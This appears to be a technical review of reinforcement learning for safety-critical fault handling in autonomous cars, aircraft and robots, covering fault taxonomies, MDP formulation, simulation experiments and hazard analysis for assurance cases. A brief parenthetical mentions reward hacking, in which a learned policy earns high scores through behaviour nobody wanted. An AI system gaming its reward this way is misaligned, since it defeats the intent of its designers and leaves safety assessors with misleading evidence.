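# Reinforcement learning for safety-critical decisions in autonomous systems with faults: what assurance would require

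## What a vehicle with a fault must decide, and how reinforcement learning would decide it

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car, a drone or a walking robot, operates without a person at the controls. When one of its parts fails, its software has to decide how to use the abilities that remain. Engineers usually write rules for this decision in advance. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program instead learns a decision rule, called a policy, by trying actions, usually in a simulator, and receiving a numerical reward for the results. It gradually settles on a policy that earns a high total reward over time. Judging whether such a policy belongs in a vehicle requires first understanding the decision it has to make, and a car with weak brakes illustrates most of what makes that decision hard.

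Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 110 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway when it loses half its braking force. With fully working brakes on a dry road, it could slow by 8 metres per second every second and stop in about 58 metres. Stopping distance is speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so halving the deceleration doubles the distance to about 117 metres. If traffic has stopped 90 metres ahead, a car with working brakes would stop with about 30 metres to spare, but the faulty car would hit the queue at just over 50 km/h.

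The car could slow to about 78 km/h and carry on. This would bring its stopping distance back to the original 58 metres, but faster traffic would close on it from behind. It could cross to the shoulder, which means changing lanes with weak brakes among drivers who don't know about the fault. Or it could stop where it is, which takes the least time but leaves it stationary in a live lane. The best choice depends on the gaps in the traffic, the distance to the next exit and how much braking the car actually has left.

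### Faults, fallback and the place where the car stops

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a component to fail, and a failure as the resulting loss of intended behaviour. If a leak in a brake line (a fault) stops the brake from gripping (a failure), the car becomes a degraded system, which still operates but with reduced control.

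In a car with driver assistance, the human driver deals with a fault. *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems* (Ackermann, 2023) explains that the fallback has to be automatic at Level 4, where nobody in the car has to be ready to take over. Its main terms come from J3016, a standard of the engineering body SAE International. A fallback becomes necessary when a relevant failure occurs or when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the automated driving system is designed to work, including weather, place, time of day and type of road. The fallback manoeuvre then brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which J3016 describes as a "stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on.

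*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) defines a safe state as one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk, and points out that a minimal risk condition may not meet this definition. A minimal risk condition is only the condition that the car's safety mechanisms happen to produce. A car that has stopped in the middle lane just past a bend has reached a minimal risk condition but may still be in serious danger.

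Engineers have disagreed about where the car should stop. In Ackermann's review of the literature, Hörwick (2011), writing about highly automated driver assistance, rules out lane changes as too complex in an emergency and has the car stop in its own lane, gently enough not to surprise drivers behind. Reschka and Maurer (2015) want it outside the flow of traffic wherever speed differences are high, visible from a good distance and out of the way of emergency vehicles. Leonhardt (2018) adds that the danger of the manoeuvre must be considered along with the danger of the final position. This trade-off is central to the motorway case, where crossing to the shoulder adds risk over the next ten seconds but reduces it over the ten minutes after that.

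Regulators have so far left open where a vehicle with a fault should stop. Proposed guidance for the United Nations rules on automated driving, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls for the vehicle to end fully stopped with the parking brake on. Depending on the situation and on what the system can still do, the vehicle may stop in its lane, stop on the shoulder, leave the motorway or drive to the nearest parking spot. SAE noted in April 2026, in a comment listed under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the UN text does not define an unsafe place to stop. The manufacturer, or a policy it has trained, therefore has to choose between stopping places.

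How far a vehicle with a fault can weigh its options depends on decisions its designers made years earlier. Stolte and colleagues classify a system's behaviour under a fault by whether it stays in a safe state, whether it still provides its function, and whether it does so at nominal performance, meaning the performance expected without a fault.

| Term | Behaviour under the fault | The car with half its braking force |
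|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Keeps its function at nominal performance or better, in a safe state | A backup brake makes up the whole loss and the trip continues as planned |
| Fail-degraded | Keeps its function below nominal performance, in a safe state | The car continues at a speed its brakes can handle |
| Fail-safe | Gives up its function and moves to a defined condition that is safe | The car ends the trip and parks clear of traffic |
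| Fail-unsafe | Cannot maintain a safe state | The car carries on at 110 km/h |

Authors define these terms differently. Some call a system fail-operational if it keeps just enough function to reach a stop, so an assessor who sees the word in a supplier's document should find out which meaning the supplier intends. The terms also apply at several levels at once. Stolte and colleagues describe an electronic steering system with two motors, one of which responds to a fault by no longer applying torque. That motor is fail-safe. The steering system is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the torque that steering needs, and fail-degraded if it can supply only part of it.

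A further condition, which matters more for assurance, is that each label holds only for a particular combination of faults. A single combination that the designers overlooked is therefore enough to invalidate a label for the whole system. Twenty distinct faults give more than a million combinations. To cope, the industry often assumes that only one fault occurs at a time, which does not cover what happens when the brakes weaken while a side radar is out.

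The same fault can also call for different hardware, depending on how the car is meant to respond. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) presents a framework for designing Level 4 vehicles in which designers choose, for each fault, whether the car should drive on normally, drive on in degraded form or only carry out a fallback manoeuvre. That choice determines which sensors, computers and actuators must keep working after the fault. The framework also checks sensor coverage by direction, since a car can have plenty of sensing overall and still lack a view in the direction it needs. Without a working view to the side and rear, the car can hardly pull onto the shoulder, and training the policy cannot restore that option.

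### The same choice as a Markov decision process

RL needs the problem in a standard form, the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts, which for the car look like this:

- The states S describe the situation at one instant: the car's speed and lane, the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it, the distance to the shoulder.
- The actions A are what the policy can command, for example amounts of steering, drive and braking.
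- The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. They cover the car's own motion and the behaviour of other drivers.
- The reward r is a number for each step, perhaps a large negative one for a collision and a small negative one for every second in a live lane.
- The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count against earlier ones.

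"Markov" refers to an assumption: the current state contains everything that bears on what happens next, so the history adds nothing. A policy π assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. Its return over one run is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

max over π of E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

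*Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) uses this formulation for a learned emergency-braking controller. The formulation suits the motorway case because it adds up consequences over time, so a lane change that scores badly over one second can still be the best choice if it leads to a much better outcome over the next minute.

Both the expectation and the discount hide choices that an assessor would want to see. An expectation is an average, so a one-in-10,000 chance of a penalty of 1,000 weighs exactly as much as a certain penalty of 0.1. If the designer charges 0.1 for a short delay, the training treats that delay and that chance of a crash as equally bad. (A poorly chosen reward also invites reward hacking, high scores from behaviour that nobody wanted.)

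The discount factor γ can determine whether the car drives to the shoulder or stops in the middle lane. Suppose the policy acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99. If a lorry hits the stationary car one minute after the fault, the collision comes 600 steps later, and its penalty is weighted by 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.002. Training would then give almost no credit for reaching the shoulder, since nearly all the benefit of the shoulder comes after the car has stopped. With γ = 0.999, the weight is about 0.55. A developer might make a change this small to keep training stable, and it could also change where the car stops.

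### What the fault changes

A policy that learned on a healthy car learned what healthy brakes do. A compact model of what goes wrong comes from robotics. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, describe the condition of a robot's joints by a health vector h, with one entry per joint. An entry of 1 means full control authority, 0 means none, and 0.6 means that 60% remains. The action that the robot carries out is then

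aᵉ = h ⊙ a

where a is the command and ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. The same model fits a car with entries for steering, drive and brakes. Losing half the braking force gives h = (1, 1, 0.5), and a command for full braking produces half of it.

The next state now depends on the executed action, so the transition probabilities change from P(s′ | s, a) to P(s′ | s, h ⊙ a). The road, the traffic and the laws of motion are unchanged, but the same command has a different effect. For light braking, a policy can compensate by commanding 0.6 to get 0.3. It cannot get more than 0.5, because that already requires the maximum command of 1. The vehicle can therefore still brake gently but not hard, which is why driving on slowly is a serious option.

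If the car could measure h, designers could add it to the state, and the enlarged problem would again be an MDP. Usually h is hidden. The car observes its speed and the vehicles around it, and those readings can be identical whether its brakes are healthy or weak. At 110 km/h with a queue 200 metres ahead, a car with healthy brakes can wait before braking, but one with weak brakes should start soon. The current observation omits information that the decision depends on, so it does not satisfy the Markov assumption. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the policy has to act on incomplete observations and infer what it can from past ones.

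Past commands and their results together reveal the fault. If the car commands 0.4 of full braking and slows as though it had commanded 0.2, the brake entry is probably near 0.5. Zhang and colleagues train a neural network, HealthNet, to infer the fault this way. It takes the last ten pairs of observation and command, plus the newest observation, and estimates h for each joint. The simulator sets h during training, so the network can learn from the squared difference between its estimate and the true value. Once the robot is in use, the true value is unavailable, and the policy works from the current observation and the estimate.

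Because h multiplies the brake command, a command of zero produces zero braking whatever h is, so a car that has not braked recently has no evidence in its history about its brakes. A walking robot keeps generating evidence about its joints because it drives them at nearly every step. A car on a motorway may cruise for many minutes without braking, while a window of ten steps, at ten steps a second, covers only the last second. A brake fault may therefore go undetected until the car needs to brake. Occasional light braking would help, though it would reduce comfort and use some energy. A policy will learn to test the brakes this way only if training includes hidden brake faults and testing for them increases its reward.

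The model also leaves out some faults, such as a jammed actuator, which holds one position regardless of the command, and a biased sensor, which corrupts what the policy observes while the actuators still work. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader description, in which an event such as a fault switches the vehicle from one mode to another. The switch can change how the vehicle moves, as a burst tyre does, or what it observes, as when a failed sensor spoils its position estimate. It can also change which states count as safe, as when something blocks the view of a crossing and the vehicle has to allow for a pedestrian it cannot see.

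Weak brakes, like the burst tyre, change which collisions the car can still avoid, but not what counts as a collision. At a given distance behind a slower lorry, the car may be able to avoid a collision before the fault but not after it.

Zheng and colleagues find that planners mostly handle internal faults reactively: a monitor identifies the fault, and a prepared response follows. That works once the fault mode is known. While it is still in doubt, a planner can choose actions that leave a good way out under each possibility. For example, a car can widen the gap ahead while the evidence about its brakes is still ambiguous. For another driver's possible cut-in, Zheng and colleagues suggest 95% as an illustrative probability at which a planner may treat the matter as settled, and they warn that whatever follows is only as reliable as that estimate. The same is true of decisions based on an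 estimate of h. An error of 0.3 in the wrong direction brings back much of the shortfall in stopping distance.

### Frozen or still learning, and where the policy sits

HealthNet's output changes from moment to moment, and the robot's behaviour changes with it, but the network and the policy both keep the parameters they had when training ended. A policy with fixed parameters is called frozen. It can adapt to a fault without learning anything new, provided its training prepared it for faults of that kind. A policy that keeps learning adjusts its parameters from what happens in service, and in principle it could come to handle a fault that nobody simulated.

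Continued learning has little attraction for a car in an emergency, because trial and error takes repeated attempts and the motorway car gets only one. Zhang and colleagues cite early work in which damaged robots recovered by finding new ways of moving, but a robot on a laboratory floor can fall over and try again. Continued learning also undermines the test evidence, because a vehicle tested in March may be running a different policy by June. A manufacturer can still improve a frozen policy by retraining it on data from the fleet and releasing a new version. Each release is then fixed, so an assessor can examine it. Freezing keeps the policy on the road the same as the one tested, though it does not make that policy safe.

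How far the policy's authority extends matters just as much. In low-level control, a learned module turns an immediate goal into actuator commands, as the emergency-braking controller and the joint policies of Zhang and colleagues do. A fault affects such a module directly through h, and the module can compensate only within the goal it has received, so a braking controller cannot decide to use the shoulder.

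One level up, the module picks the manoeuvre and conventional controllers carry it out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) considers lane keeping, lane changes and merging, and contrasts learning with the rule-based and model-based systems that usually make these decisions. A learned policy is appealing because it needs no accurate model of traffic in advance. However, the same paper notes that many existing systems of this type still work best in structured, well-defined traffic, and motorway traffic around a failing car is unlikely to be either. Still, the car chooses between slowing, changing lanes and stopping at this level, and these options are few enough for a person to check against simple conditions. In a highway model in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one such condition is whether the car has enough distance left to slow to the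 speed of the vehicle in front. Halving the braking force doubles the distance needed. A check that still assumes healthy brakes will approve manoeuvres that end in a crash, so both the check and the policy need the estimate of h.

A learned module can also serve as the whole driving policy, turning observations into steering and throttle values. *CRRL* (2026) adds a separate recovery module to such a policy, which was trained beforehand in the CARLA driving simulator. The recovery module steps in after a collision, when the car has left the driving lane or is more than two metres from the nearest road waypoint (a point that marks the road in the simulator), or when it has stayed below 0.5 km/h for more than 50 steps. It then chooses among short commands; at very low speed there are three in reverse and three forward. These triggers detect that driving has already gone wrong, whatever the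 cause. That may be enough to free a stuck car at a roundabout, but on a motorway recovery has to start before a collision. When one network does the whole task, an assessor also has only steering and throttle values to inspect, with no intermediate decision such as "move to the shoulder".

Wherever the module sits, judging it involves verification, validation and an assurance case. Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements. Validation checks that a system meeting those requirements is safe enough in the conditions where people will use it. An assurance case, which car makers and regulators often call a "safety case", is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The proposed UN global regulation (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026) would require manufacturers to document such a case and to test in simulation, on a track and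 on real roads.

Ackermann's thesis shows how large the gap between verification and validation can be, even without learning. It describes Safe Halt, a fallback system that stops an automated vehicle when the main perception or planning software has failed. Safe Halt follows an emergency path prepared in advance and uses independent sensors to detect obstacles. A reference version met its specified requirements in tests, but Ackermann still recommends validation in public traffic, where other drivers have to react to a car that is stopping for no reason they can see.

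## Deciding whether a learned policy is worth using

An engineer can prepare a car for brake faults without training a policy. A second brake circuit could make up for the lost force. A fixed rule could stop the car in its lane. A planner, a program that predicts the results of possible manoeuvres and picks the best, could account for the car's reduced braking capacity. A learned policy is worth its extra burden of proof only if it outperforms these options or adds something to them.

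Redundant hardware is the only option that restores the capability lost to a fault. If a backup brake covers the whole loss, the motorway car can again stop in 58 metres, whereas software can only decide how to use the remaining half of the deceleration. However, duplicate parts add cost and weight, and a single event such as a loss of electrical power can disable both. A calculation can sometimes replace a spare sensor, but it can't replace missing braking force. Kim and Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Fail-Operational Systems with Disentangled Dual-Skill Variables*, cite work in which a car estimates its steering angle from other signals after a sensor fails.

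One advantage of a fixed rule such as "brake to a stop in the current lane" is that an assessor can read it in a minute and work out where it fails. This rule has two serious but predictable failings: from 110 km/h, the car with weak brakes will hit anything stationary within 117 metres, and it will block a live lane wherever it stops.

A planner can compare staying in the lane with pulling onto the shoulder. For a known brake fault, the engineer halves the available deceleration in the planner's equations of motion, and the same program works out which gaps and lane changes remain possible. According to Zheng and colleagues, a supervisor for such a vehicle should keep it within a set of states from which some available action always keeps it inside the set. Formally, for every state x in the set there is an action u such that f(x, u) is also in the set, where f describes the vehicle's motion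 under the fault. For a car behind a slower lorry, the set would contain the combinations of speed and gap from which the car can still avoid a collision.

While it is still uncertain whether the brakes are weak, a planner can build a tree of possible futures that starts with one shared stretch of driving and then splits into separate continuations for healthy and weak brakes. Such trees grow quickly. Three possible conditions at each of ten steps give 59,049 sequences, so practical planners follow only a few branches over a short period. They also cover only the faults whose general form the designers foresaw.

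### How far the case for learning reaches a car

The best argument for RL is that a robot can have more fault conditions than anyone could design separate controllers for. Zhang and colleagues tested their policies on several robots, including the Go2, which has four legs and twelve joints. If each joint can be healthy or at one of four reduced strengths, the robot can be in 5¹² conditions, or about 244 million. A policy can be trained on a random sample of these and may also work in conditions outside that sample.

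A trained policy also chooses actions quickly, because training does the searching before the emergency. In *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (Dally and van Kampen, 2022), the larger network in a jet controller needs only about 5,000 multiplications per decision, a trivial load for a modern processor even at 100 decisions a second. A planner has to search while the car is closing on the queue, and its model may be wrong by then. *Transformer-Based Fault-Tolerant Control for Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Giral, Gómez and colleagues, 2024) points out that model-based control of this kind needs a precise model of the aircraft, which nobody has when the aircraft has just lost part of a wing.

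The argument from the number of fault combinations is weaker for a car choosing a manoeuvre. A leaking brake line, worn pads and a failed pump are different faults, but all of them reach the planner as a lower available deceleration. For this decision, a few quantities may be enough to describe any combination of such faults: how hard the car can brake, how sharply it can steer, how much drive it has left and in which directions it can see. A planner that accepts any values of these quantities does not need a separate design for each combination. This approach fails where a fault's effects interact in ways that a short list cannot capture. A damaged wing, for example, changes lift, drag, roll and yaw together.

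A planner's assumptions are also explicit. An assessor who suspects that it still assumes healthy brakes can find the braking value it uses and check it. A network's assumptions are spread across its parameters and reflect whatever the training simulator happened to contain. Choosing between these arguments requires experiments in which a learned policy and a simpler option are tested on the same fault, and the clearest comparisons come from aircraft.

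### Aircraft with jammed or damaged controls

Dally and van Kampen trained their controller on a simulation of a Cessna Citation 500 business jet. They used soft actor-critic, an RL algorithm that rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied as well as for doing its task. One network turned the altitude error into a target pitch angle, and a second moved the elevator, ailerons and rudder. A conventional controller controlled the airspeed. The researchers trained each network for about a million steps on a healthy aircraft, then froze both.

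They next introduced six failures that the networks had never met, all in simulation:

- a rudder jammed at 15 degrees
- ailerons with 70% less effect
- an elevator limited to 2.5 degrees either way
- the partial loss of the horizontal tail
- ice on the wings
- a sudden backward shift of 300 kg of cargo

The jet stayed stable in all six cases. With weak ailerons, it followed the commanded roll almost as well as before because the controller more than doubled the aileron deflection. With a jammed rudder, roll and pitch settled about 15 and 5 degrees from their targets, but the jet still completed its climb.

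Part of this tolerance probably comes from the controller adding a small increment to the current deflection at each step, so it can keep adjusting the deflection for as long as an error persists. Conventional controllers often do something similar by accumulating past errors. The method works as long as the actuator has travel to spare, as the jet's ailerons did. It would not help a car that is already braking as hard as it can.

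Dally and van Kampen's comparison with other methods is loose because the published results they use for other controllers came from different conditions. One earlier controller, for instance, had to deal with uneven thrust as well as a jammed rudder. Training was also unreliable, with only seven of 27 runs (26%) meeting the accuracy target on the healthy aircraft. A developer can discard the runs that missed the target, so this need not make the chosen controller unsafe. But the accuracy test included no fault, and the paper shows only one simulated flight per failure. Another network that passed the same test might behave differently with a jammed rudder.

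Giral and colleagues compared five controllers on a simulated fixed-wing drone, with 100 flights for each fault. The baseline was a conventional autopilot built from PID loops, which correct an error based on its current size, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. The second used RL to adjust the settings of those loops. The third was an RL policy trained only on a healthy drone, and the fourth was an RL policy trained while the simulator randomly varied the drone's aerodynamics, weight and balance.

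The fifth was the team's own design, a transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models). It learned from flights by a "teacher" policy that had access to the drone's true physical condition in the simulator. The transformer itself had to infer that condition from the last 60 steps, or six seconds, of flight.

The test faults were specific kinds of damage that the controllers were not trained on, although many of the individual changes fell within the range of the random variations used in training. The table gives the percentage of flights that ended in a crash.

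| Fault | PID autopilot | PID with RL-adjusted settings | RL, healthy drone only | RL, varied training | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed rudder | 20 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aileron at half effect | 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted elevator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Landing gear suddenly lowered | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted centre of gravity | 28 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Damaged tail | 28 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
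| Damaged wing | 92 | 60 | 100 | 9 | 4 |

The policy trained only on a healthy drone survived every flight under six different faults but crashed in every flight with a damaged wing. An assessor who had seen only the results for those six faults would have had no reason to expect this, which shows the risk of extrapolating from tested faults to untested ones. Whether the policy crashes less often than the conventional autopilot depends on how often each fault occurs in service. If the first six faults are equally common, the policy crashes less often overall unless wing damage makes up more than about two thirds of all faults.

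Varied training cut wing-damage crashes from 100% to 9%. The further drop to 4% with the transformer could easily be chance, since the difference is only five flights in 100. Adding RL to the conventional autopilot gave mixed results, and crashes became more frequent with a jammed rudder and a weak aileron. A partly conventional design therefore does not automatically keep the reliability of its conventional part.

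These are the strongest results for RL against a simpler option, but that option was an autopilot designed for an undamaged drone. Giral and colleagues mention sliding-mode control, a conventional method that tolerates large errors in the model, but did not compare RL with it. The experiment therefore does not show whether RL would beat a controller designed for damage.

### Robots that lose a joint or a wheel

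Zhang and colleagues instead compared their new policy with two other RL policies. One had trained on a healthy robot, and the other had trained with weakened joints but received no estimate of joint health. The new policy trained with the same faults and did receive an estimate. They trained each method three times and ran all tests in simulation, with the same kind of faults as in training. A weakened joint kept 70%, 50%, 30% or none of its strength.

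| Task | Healthy training | Practice with faults, no health estimate | Practice with faults and a health estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie (two legs), flat ground, total reward | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Go2 (four legs), flat ground, total reward | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Robot arm stacking cubes, success rate | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Robot arm opening a drawer or cabinet, success rate | 59.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% |

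Practice with faults alone helped the robot surprisingly little, whereas it prevented most of the crashes in the drone experiment. Memory may explain the difference. The drone's RL algorithm, DreamerV3, carries information forward from earlier steps, so the policy could infer what had changed. The robot policy without a health estimate had no comparable summary of its recent past. If this is right, a driving policy needs both practice with faults and some way to recognise them from past behaviour. Detail about the fault also matters. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the estimate for each joint with a single overall health score, performance fell to 82.3% of the full method's.

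Their largest gain, 928%, came from Cassie with six to eight weakened joints, where total reward rose from 3.94 to 40.50. The percentage is so high mainly because the baseline had almost completely failed. The new policy beat the one trained without faults in 84.2% of Cassie's fault conditions, and an assessor would want to know what the other 15.8% had in common. The tests also covered only a small fraction of the possible faults. With eight weakened joints, the Go2 has about 32 million combinations of joints and strengths, of which the team tested 256. Having so many combinations makes both hand-written controllers and thorough testing impractical.

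Kim and Kim studied something closer to a road vehicle, a four-wheeled delivery robot with a separate motor for each wheel, simulated in CARLA. Their method learns the path separately from how to drive it. A single number summarises how the robot currently responds to commands. When the robot strays too far from its intended path, the system adjusts that number until the error shrinks, without changing the network. They trained it on a standard robot and on versions with enlarged wheels on one side. In the tests, one wheel suddenly lost its motor, which had never happened in training.

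The baseline was an ordinary soft actor-critic policy. When the front left wheel lost drive during a right turn, the baseline strayed up to 112 cm from its path and the adaptive policy up to 39 cm. When the front right wheel lost drive during a left turn, the two were almost equal, at up to 56 cm for the baseline and 54 cm for the adaptive policy. On an undamaged standard robot, the ability to adapt slightly reduced accuracy, with an average error of 2.5 cm against the baseline's 0.5 cm.

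In related tests that suddenly changed a wheel's size, the robot also needed between 0.4 and 1.8 seconds to straighten out. That delay is tolerable at about 3 metres per second, but a car at 110 km/h covers 55 metres in 1.8 seconds. Kim and Kim also assume that the robot can still perceive its surroundings well enough, so their results do not extend to failed sensors.

A robot with twelve joints can shift work from a weak joint to strong ones, and a robot with four motors can drive on three. Most cars lack this redundancy. An ordinary car has one steering system, and if its brakes are weak, only engine braking and the road can help slow it. The results for robots therefore apply better to cars with a motor and brake at each wheel than to ordinary cars.

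### Cars choosing a way out

Choosing between the shoulder, the next exit and the current lane is a different problem from keeping a damaged machine stable. *Decision-Making in Fallback Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) studies a similar choice, although the fault is in another car. A vehicle ahead suddenly slows because of a mechanical defect while a faster one approaches in the lane to the right. The learning car can slow down behind the defective vehicle, change lanes, or let the fast vehicle pass and then change lanes. The cars were simulated TurtleBot3 robots, which are small and wheeled with a top speed of 0.22 metres per second, and the simulation assumed perfect perception and control.

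The researchers trained the policy 100 times from scratch with identical settings. In 38 runs it learned to change lanes, and in nine it learned to follow slowly. The other 53 runs all converged on behavior that led to a collision. In 25 of them the fast vehicle rear-ended the learning car, in 17 the learning car hit the defective vehicle, and in 11 it collided side-on with the fast vehicle. The policy never learned to wait and then change lanes.

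The paper attributes the split to early luck. Learning began after 64 practice episodes, and a run with too few successes among them had little to learn from. The rate of random actions fell by 1% per episode whether or not the car had succeeded, so by episode 200 the policy was choosing a random action only about 13% of the time.

As with the jet, a developer could keep one of the 47 successful networks and discard the rest, but it is harder to see why anyone would need it here. The paper calls slow following easy but inefficient, and a few lines of conventional code should produce it every time in this scenario. The learned lane change saves time, but it means the car also has to deal with the fast vehicle.

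The successful networks may not work in other traffic either. Each one receives positions and angles but no speeds. It could succeed without speeds because the other vehicles always drove at the same ones, but a vehicle approaching twice as fast would give it the same inputs at any given instant.

Another way to use RL is to learn several ways out in advance. Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues, in *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios*, a 2022 conference paper, consider a simulated car turning left across oncoming traffic. It can speed up and pass in front of the first vehicle or slow down and pass between two. Ordinary training keeps only the better option, which is a problem if a sensor becomes less accurate and the narrow gap in front of the first vehicle becomes too risky. Their method trains an additional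 policy with a penalty for resembling the first:

penalty = α / (M + δ)

M measures the distance between the two policies' routes through the possible states, α sets the size of the penalty, and δ keeps the penalty finite when the routes coincide. The penalty grows as the new policy gets closer to the old one. This produces a set of alternative policies, but the vehicle still needs a reliable way to notice the fault and choose among them.

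*CRRL* addresses recovery after something has already gone wrong, but none of its tests includes a broken component. Its results are still relevant because they show what can happen when engineers attach fixed rules to a learned policy. The tests covered a straight road, a roundabout and a T-junction in CARLA, with 20 episodes for each arrangement. Without any recovery module, the original driving policy was stalled for 27% to 67% of the time.

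On the straight road, adding fixed recovery rules to that policy reduced the average distance from 36 to 22 metres and the average reward from 92 to −44. After a rule had freed the car, the policy tended to repeat the action that had got the car stuck, because the policy had not been trained with the rules. The researchers then retrained it with the recovery module active. They added a reward for recovery actions that a statistical model, built from driving logs, rated as unlikely to end in a collision.

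Retraining helped the policy and the rules to work together. Compared with the original policy without recovery, the average reward rose from 57 to 99 at the roundabout and from −48 to −4 at the T-junction, but fell from 92 to 51 on the straight road. Collisions rose everywhere:

| Scenario | Collisions per episode, original policy | Collisions per episode, retrained policy with recovery rules |
|---|---|---|
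| Straight road | 0.85 | 3.95 |
| Roundabout | 0.75 | 5.30 |
| T-junction | 1.00 | 2.55 |

The researchers attribute most of the increase to the recovery manoeuvres and say the collision counts are too high for safe deployment. At the roundabout, reward rose by 74% while collisions increased sevenfold, so an assessor who looked only at reward would have recorded an improvement. The tests did not include a conventional planner, so they do not show whether RL was a sensible starting point for this task.

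### What carries over to physical vehicles

All the fault experiments described above took place in simulation. A simulator can weaken a joint by exactly 50% and keep it there, whereas a real motor may overheat, stick or lose strength intermittently. The CRRL researchers note that CARLA does not fully reproduce sensor noise, actuator behaviour or unpredictable human drivers. Dally and van Kampen built their controller with later flights on a research aircraft in mind, and Zhang and colleagues name real hardware as their next step.

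A physical trial is informative only if it includes the fault in question. CRRL's literature review cites Recovery RL, a 2021 method in which a second policy takes over when the first comes close to breaking a safety limit, with a reported gain of roughly threefold on real robots. That supports the idea of a separate recovery policy on physical machines, but recovering after a motor fails is a different problem from staying within a limit when all the parts work.

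Claims about RL in commercial vehicles need similar care. Three of the left-turn study's four authors worked at Renault Software Labs, but this does not establish that Renault's cars use the method. A company that says it uses RL might use it to train the simulated drivers that its software meets in testing, to tune a conventional planner or to control the car itself. Even a car with a learned driving policy may hand over to fixed rules when a component fails. An assessor should ask the company which of these applies and treat the matter as unknown until it answers.

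The evidence for a learned policy is therefore strongest in low-level control, on machines with many actuators and faults that are hard to model. The developer still has to show that the learned policy is better at choosing where the motorway car stops than a planner with the same information about the fault. A fair test would give the policy and the planner the same estimate of braking force, the same traffic and the same time to respond, and would compare collisions and stopping places instead of reward.

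| Question | What simulation has shown | What these experiments leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Can a frozen policy handle a fault that was absent from training? | Yes, for several aircraft faults (Dally and van Kampen; Giral and colleagues) and for a lost wheel motor (Kim and Kim) | Which new faults will defeat it, and how it performs on physical machines |
| Does RL beat conventional control? | It crashed less often than a PID autopilot under most faults, provided that training was varied (Giral and colleagues) | How it compares with redundant hardware, or with a planner or controller designed for the fault |
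| Does an estimate of the fault help? | Yes, for weakened robot joints (Zhang and colleagues) | Jammed joints, delayed responses and sensor faults |
| Can a policy learn which manoeuvre to choose? | In 47 of 100 training runs, with the defect in another vehicle (*Decision-Making in Fallback Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*) | Whether a car with its own fault can choose a good place to stop |
| Can a learned policy work with fixed recovery rules? | Yes, after joint training, but with many more collisions (*CRRL*) | Whether the combination can be safe, and whether it copes with component faults |

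## Writing the safety requirements and the assurance case

A fair comparison between a learned policy and a planner requires a standard that both must meet, as does any later decision to deploy. "The car shall remain safe when its brakes weaken" cannot serve as this standard because no test result could show that a policy had violated it. A hazard analysis turns that aim into requirements that a policy can fail in a test. The assurance case is the argument, based on evidence, that the policy meets those requirements.

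### From a weak brake to a requirement

Under ISO 26262, car makers begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Sivakumar's master's thesis, *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), describes the steps. Engineers combine a function such as braking with guide words such as "less", "too fast" or "unintended" to list possible malfunctions. They pair each malfunction with a driving situation, then rate each pair for severity (S0 to S3), exposure to the situation (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, and engineers set a safety goal for each event assigned one of these levels.

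For the motorway car, the malfunction is "less braking than commanded" and the situation is traffic at 110 km/h. A crash into a stationary queue could kill (S3), and cars spend much of their time on fast roads (E4). A Level 4 car has nobody ready to notice the soft brakes and steer away, as the driver of an ordinary car might, so the developer would struggle to justify a rating lower than C3. Together these ratings give level D, the strictest.

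HARA starts from malfunctions, but a learned policy can also cause harm when every part works as designed. Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) covers these cases by examining each command in its context. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, applied it to a proposed flight test in which a network trained by RL would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted one. A command can be unsafe because the controller gives it in the wrong context, fails to give it when needed, gives it too early or too late, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. Applying the same questions to the car produces entries like these:

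| Fault | Situation | Harmful action | Harmful delay or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at half force | A stationary queue comes into view 200 metres ahead | Holding speed | Reaching full braking more than 2.7 seconds later |
| Brakes at half force | Clear shoulder, faster traffic behind | Stopping in the middle lane | Starting the lane change only after slowing far below the speed of the traffic |
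| Failed radar on the shoulder side | Traffic in the next lane | Changing lanes without a view of the gap | Waiting beside a gap until it closes |
| Weak steering | Lane change under way | Turning more sharply than the steering allows | Straightening too soon and stopping across two lanes |
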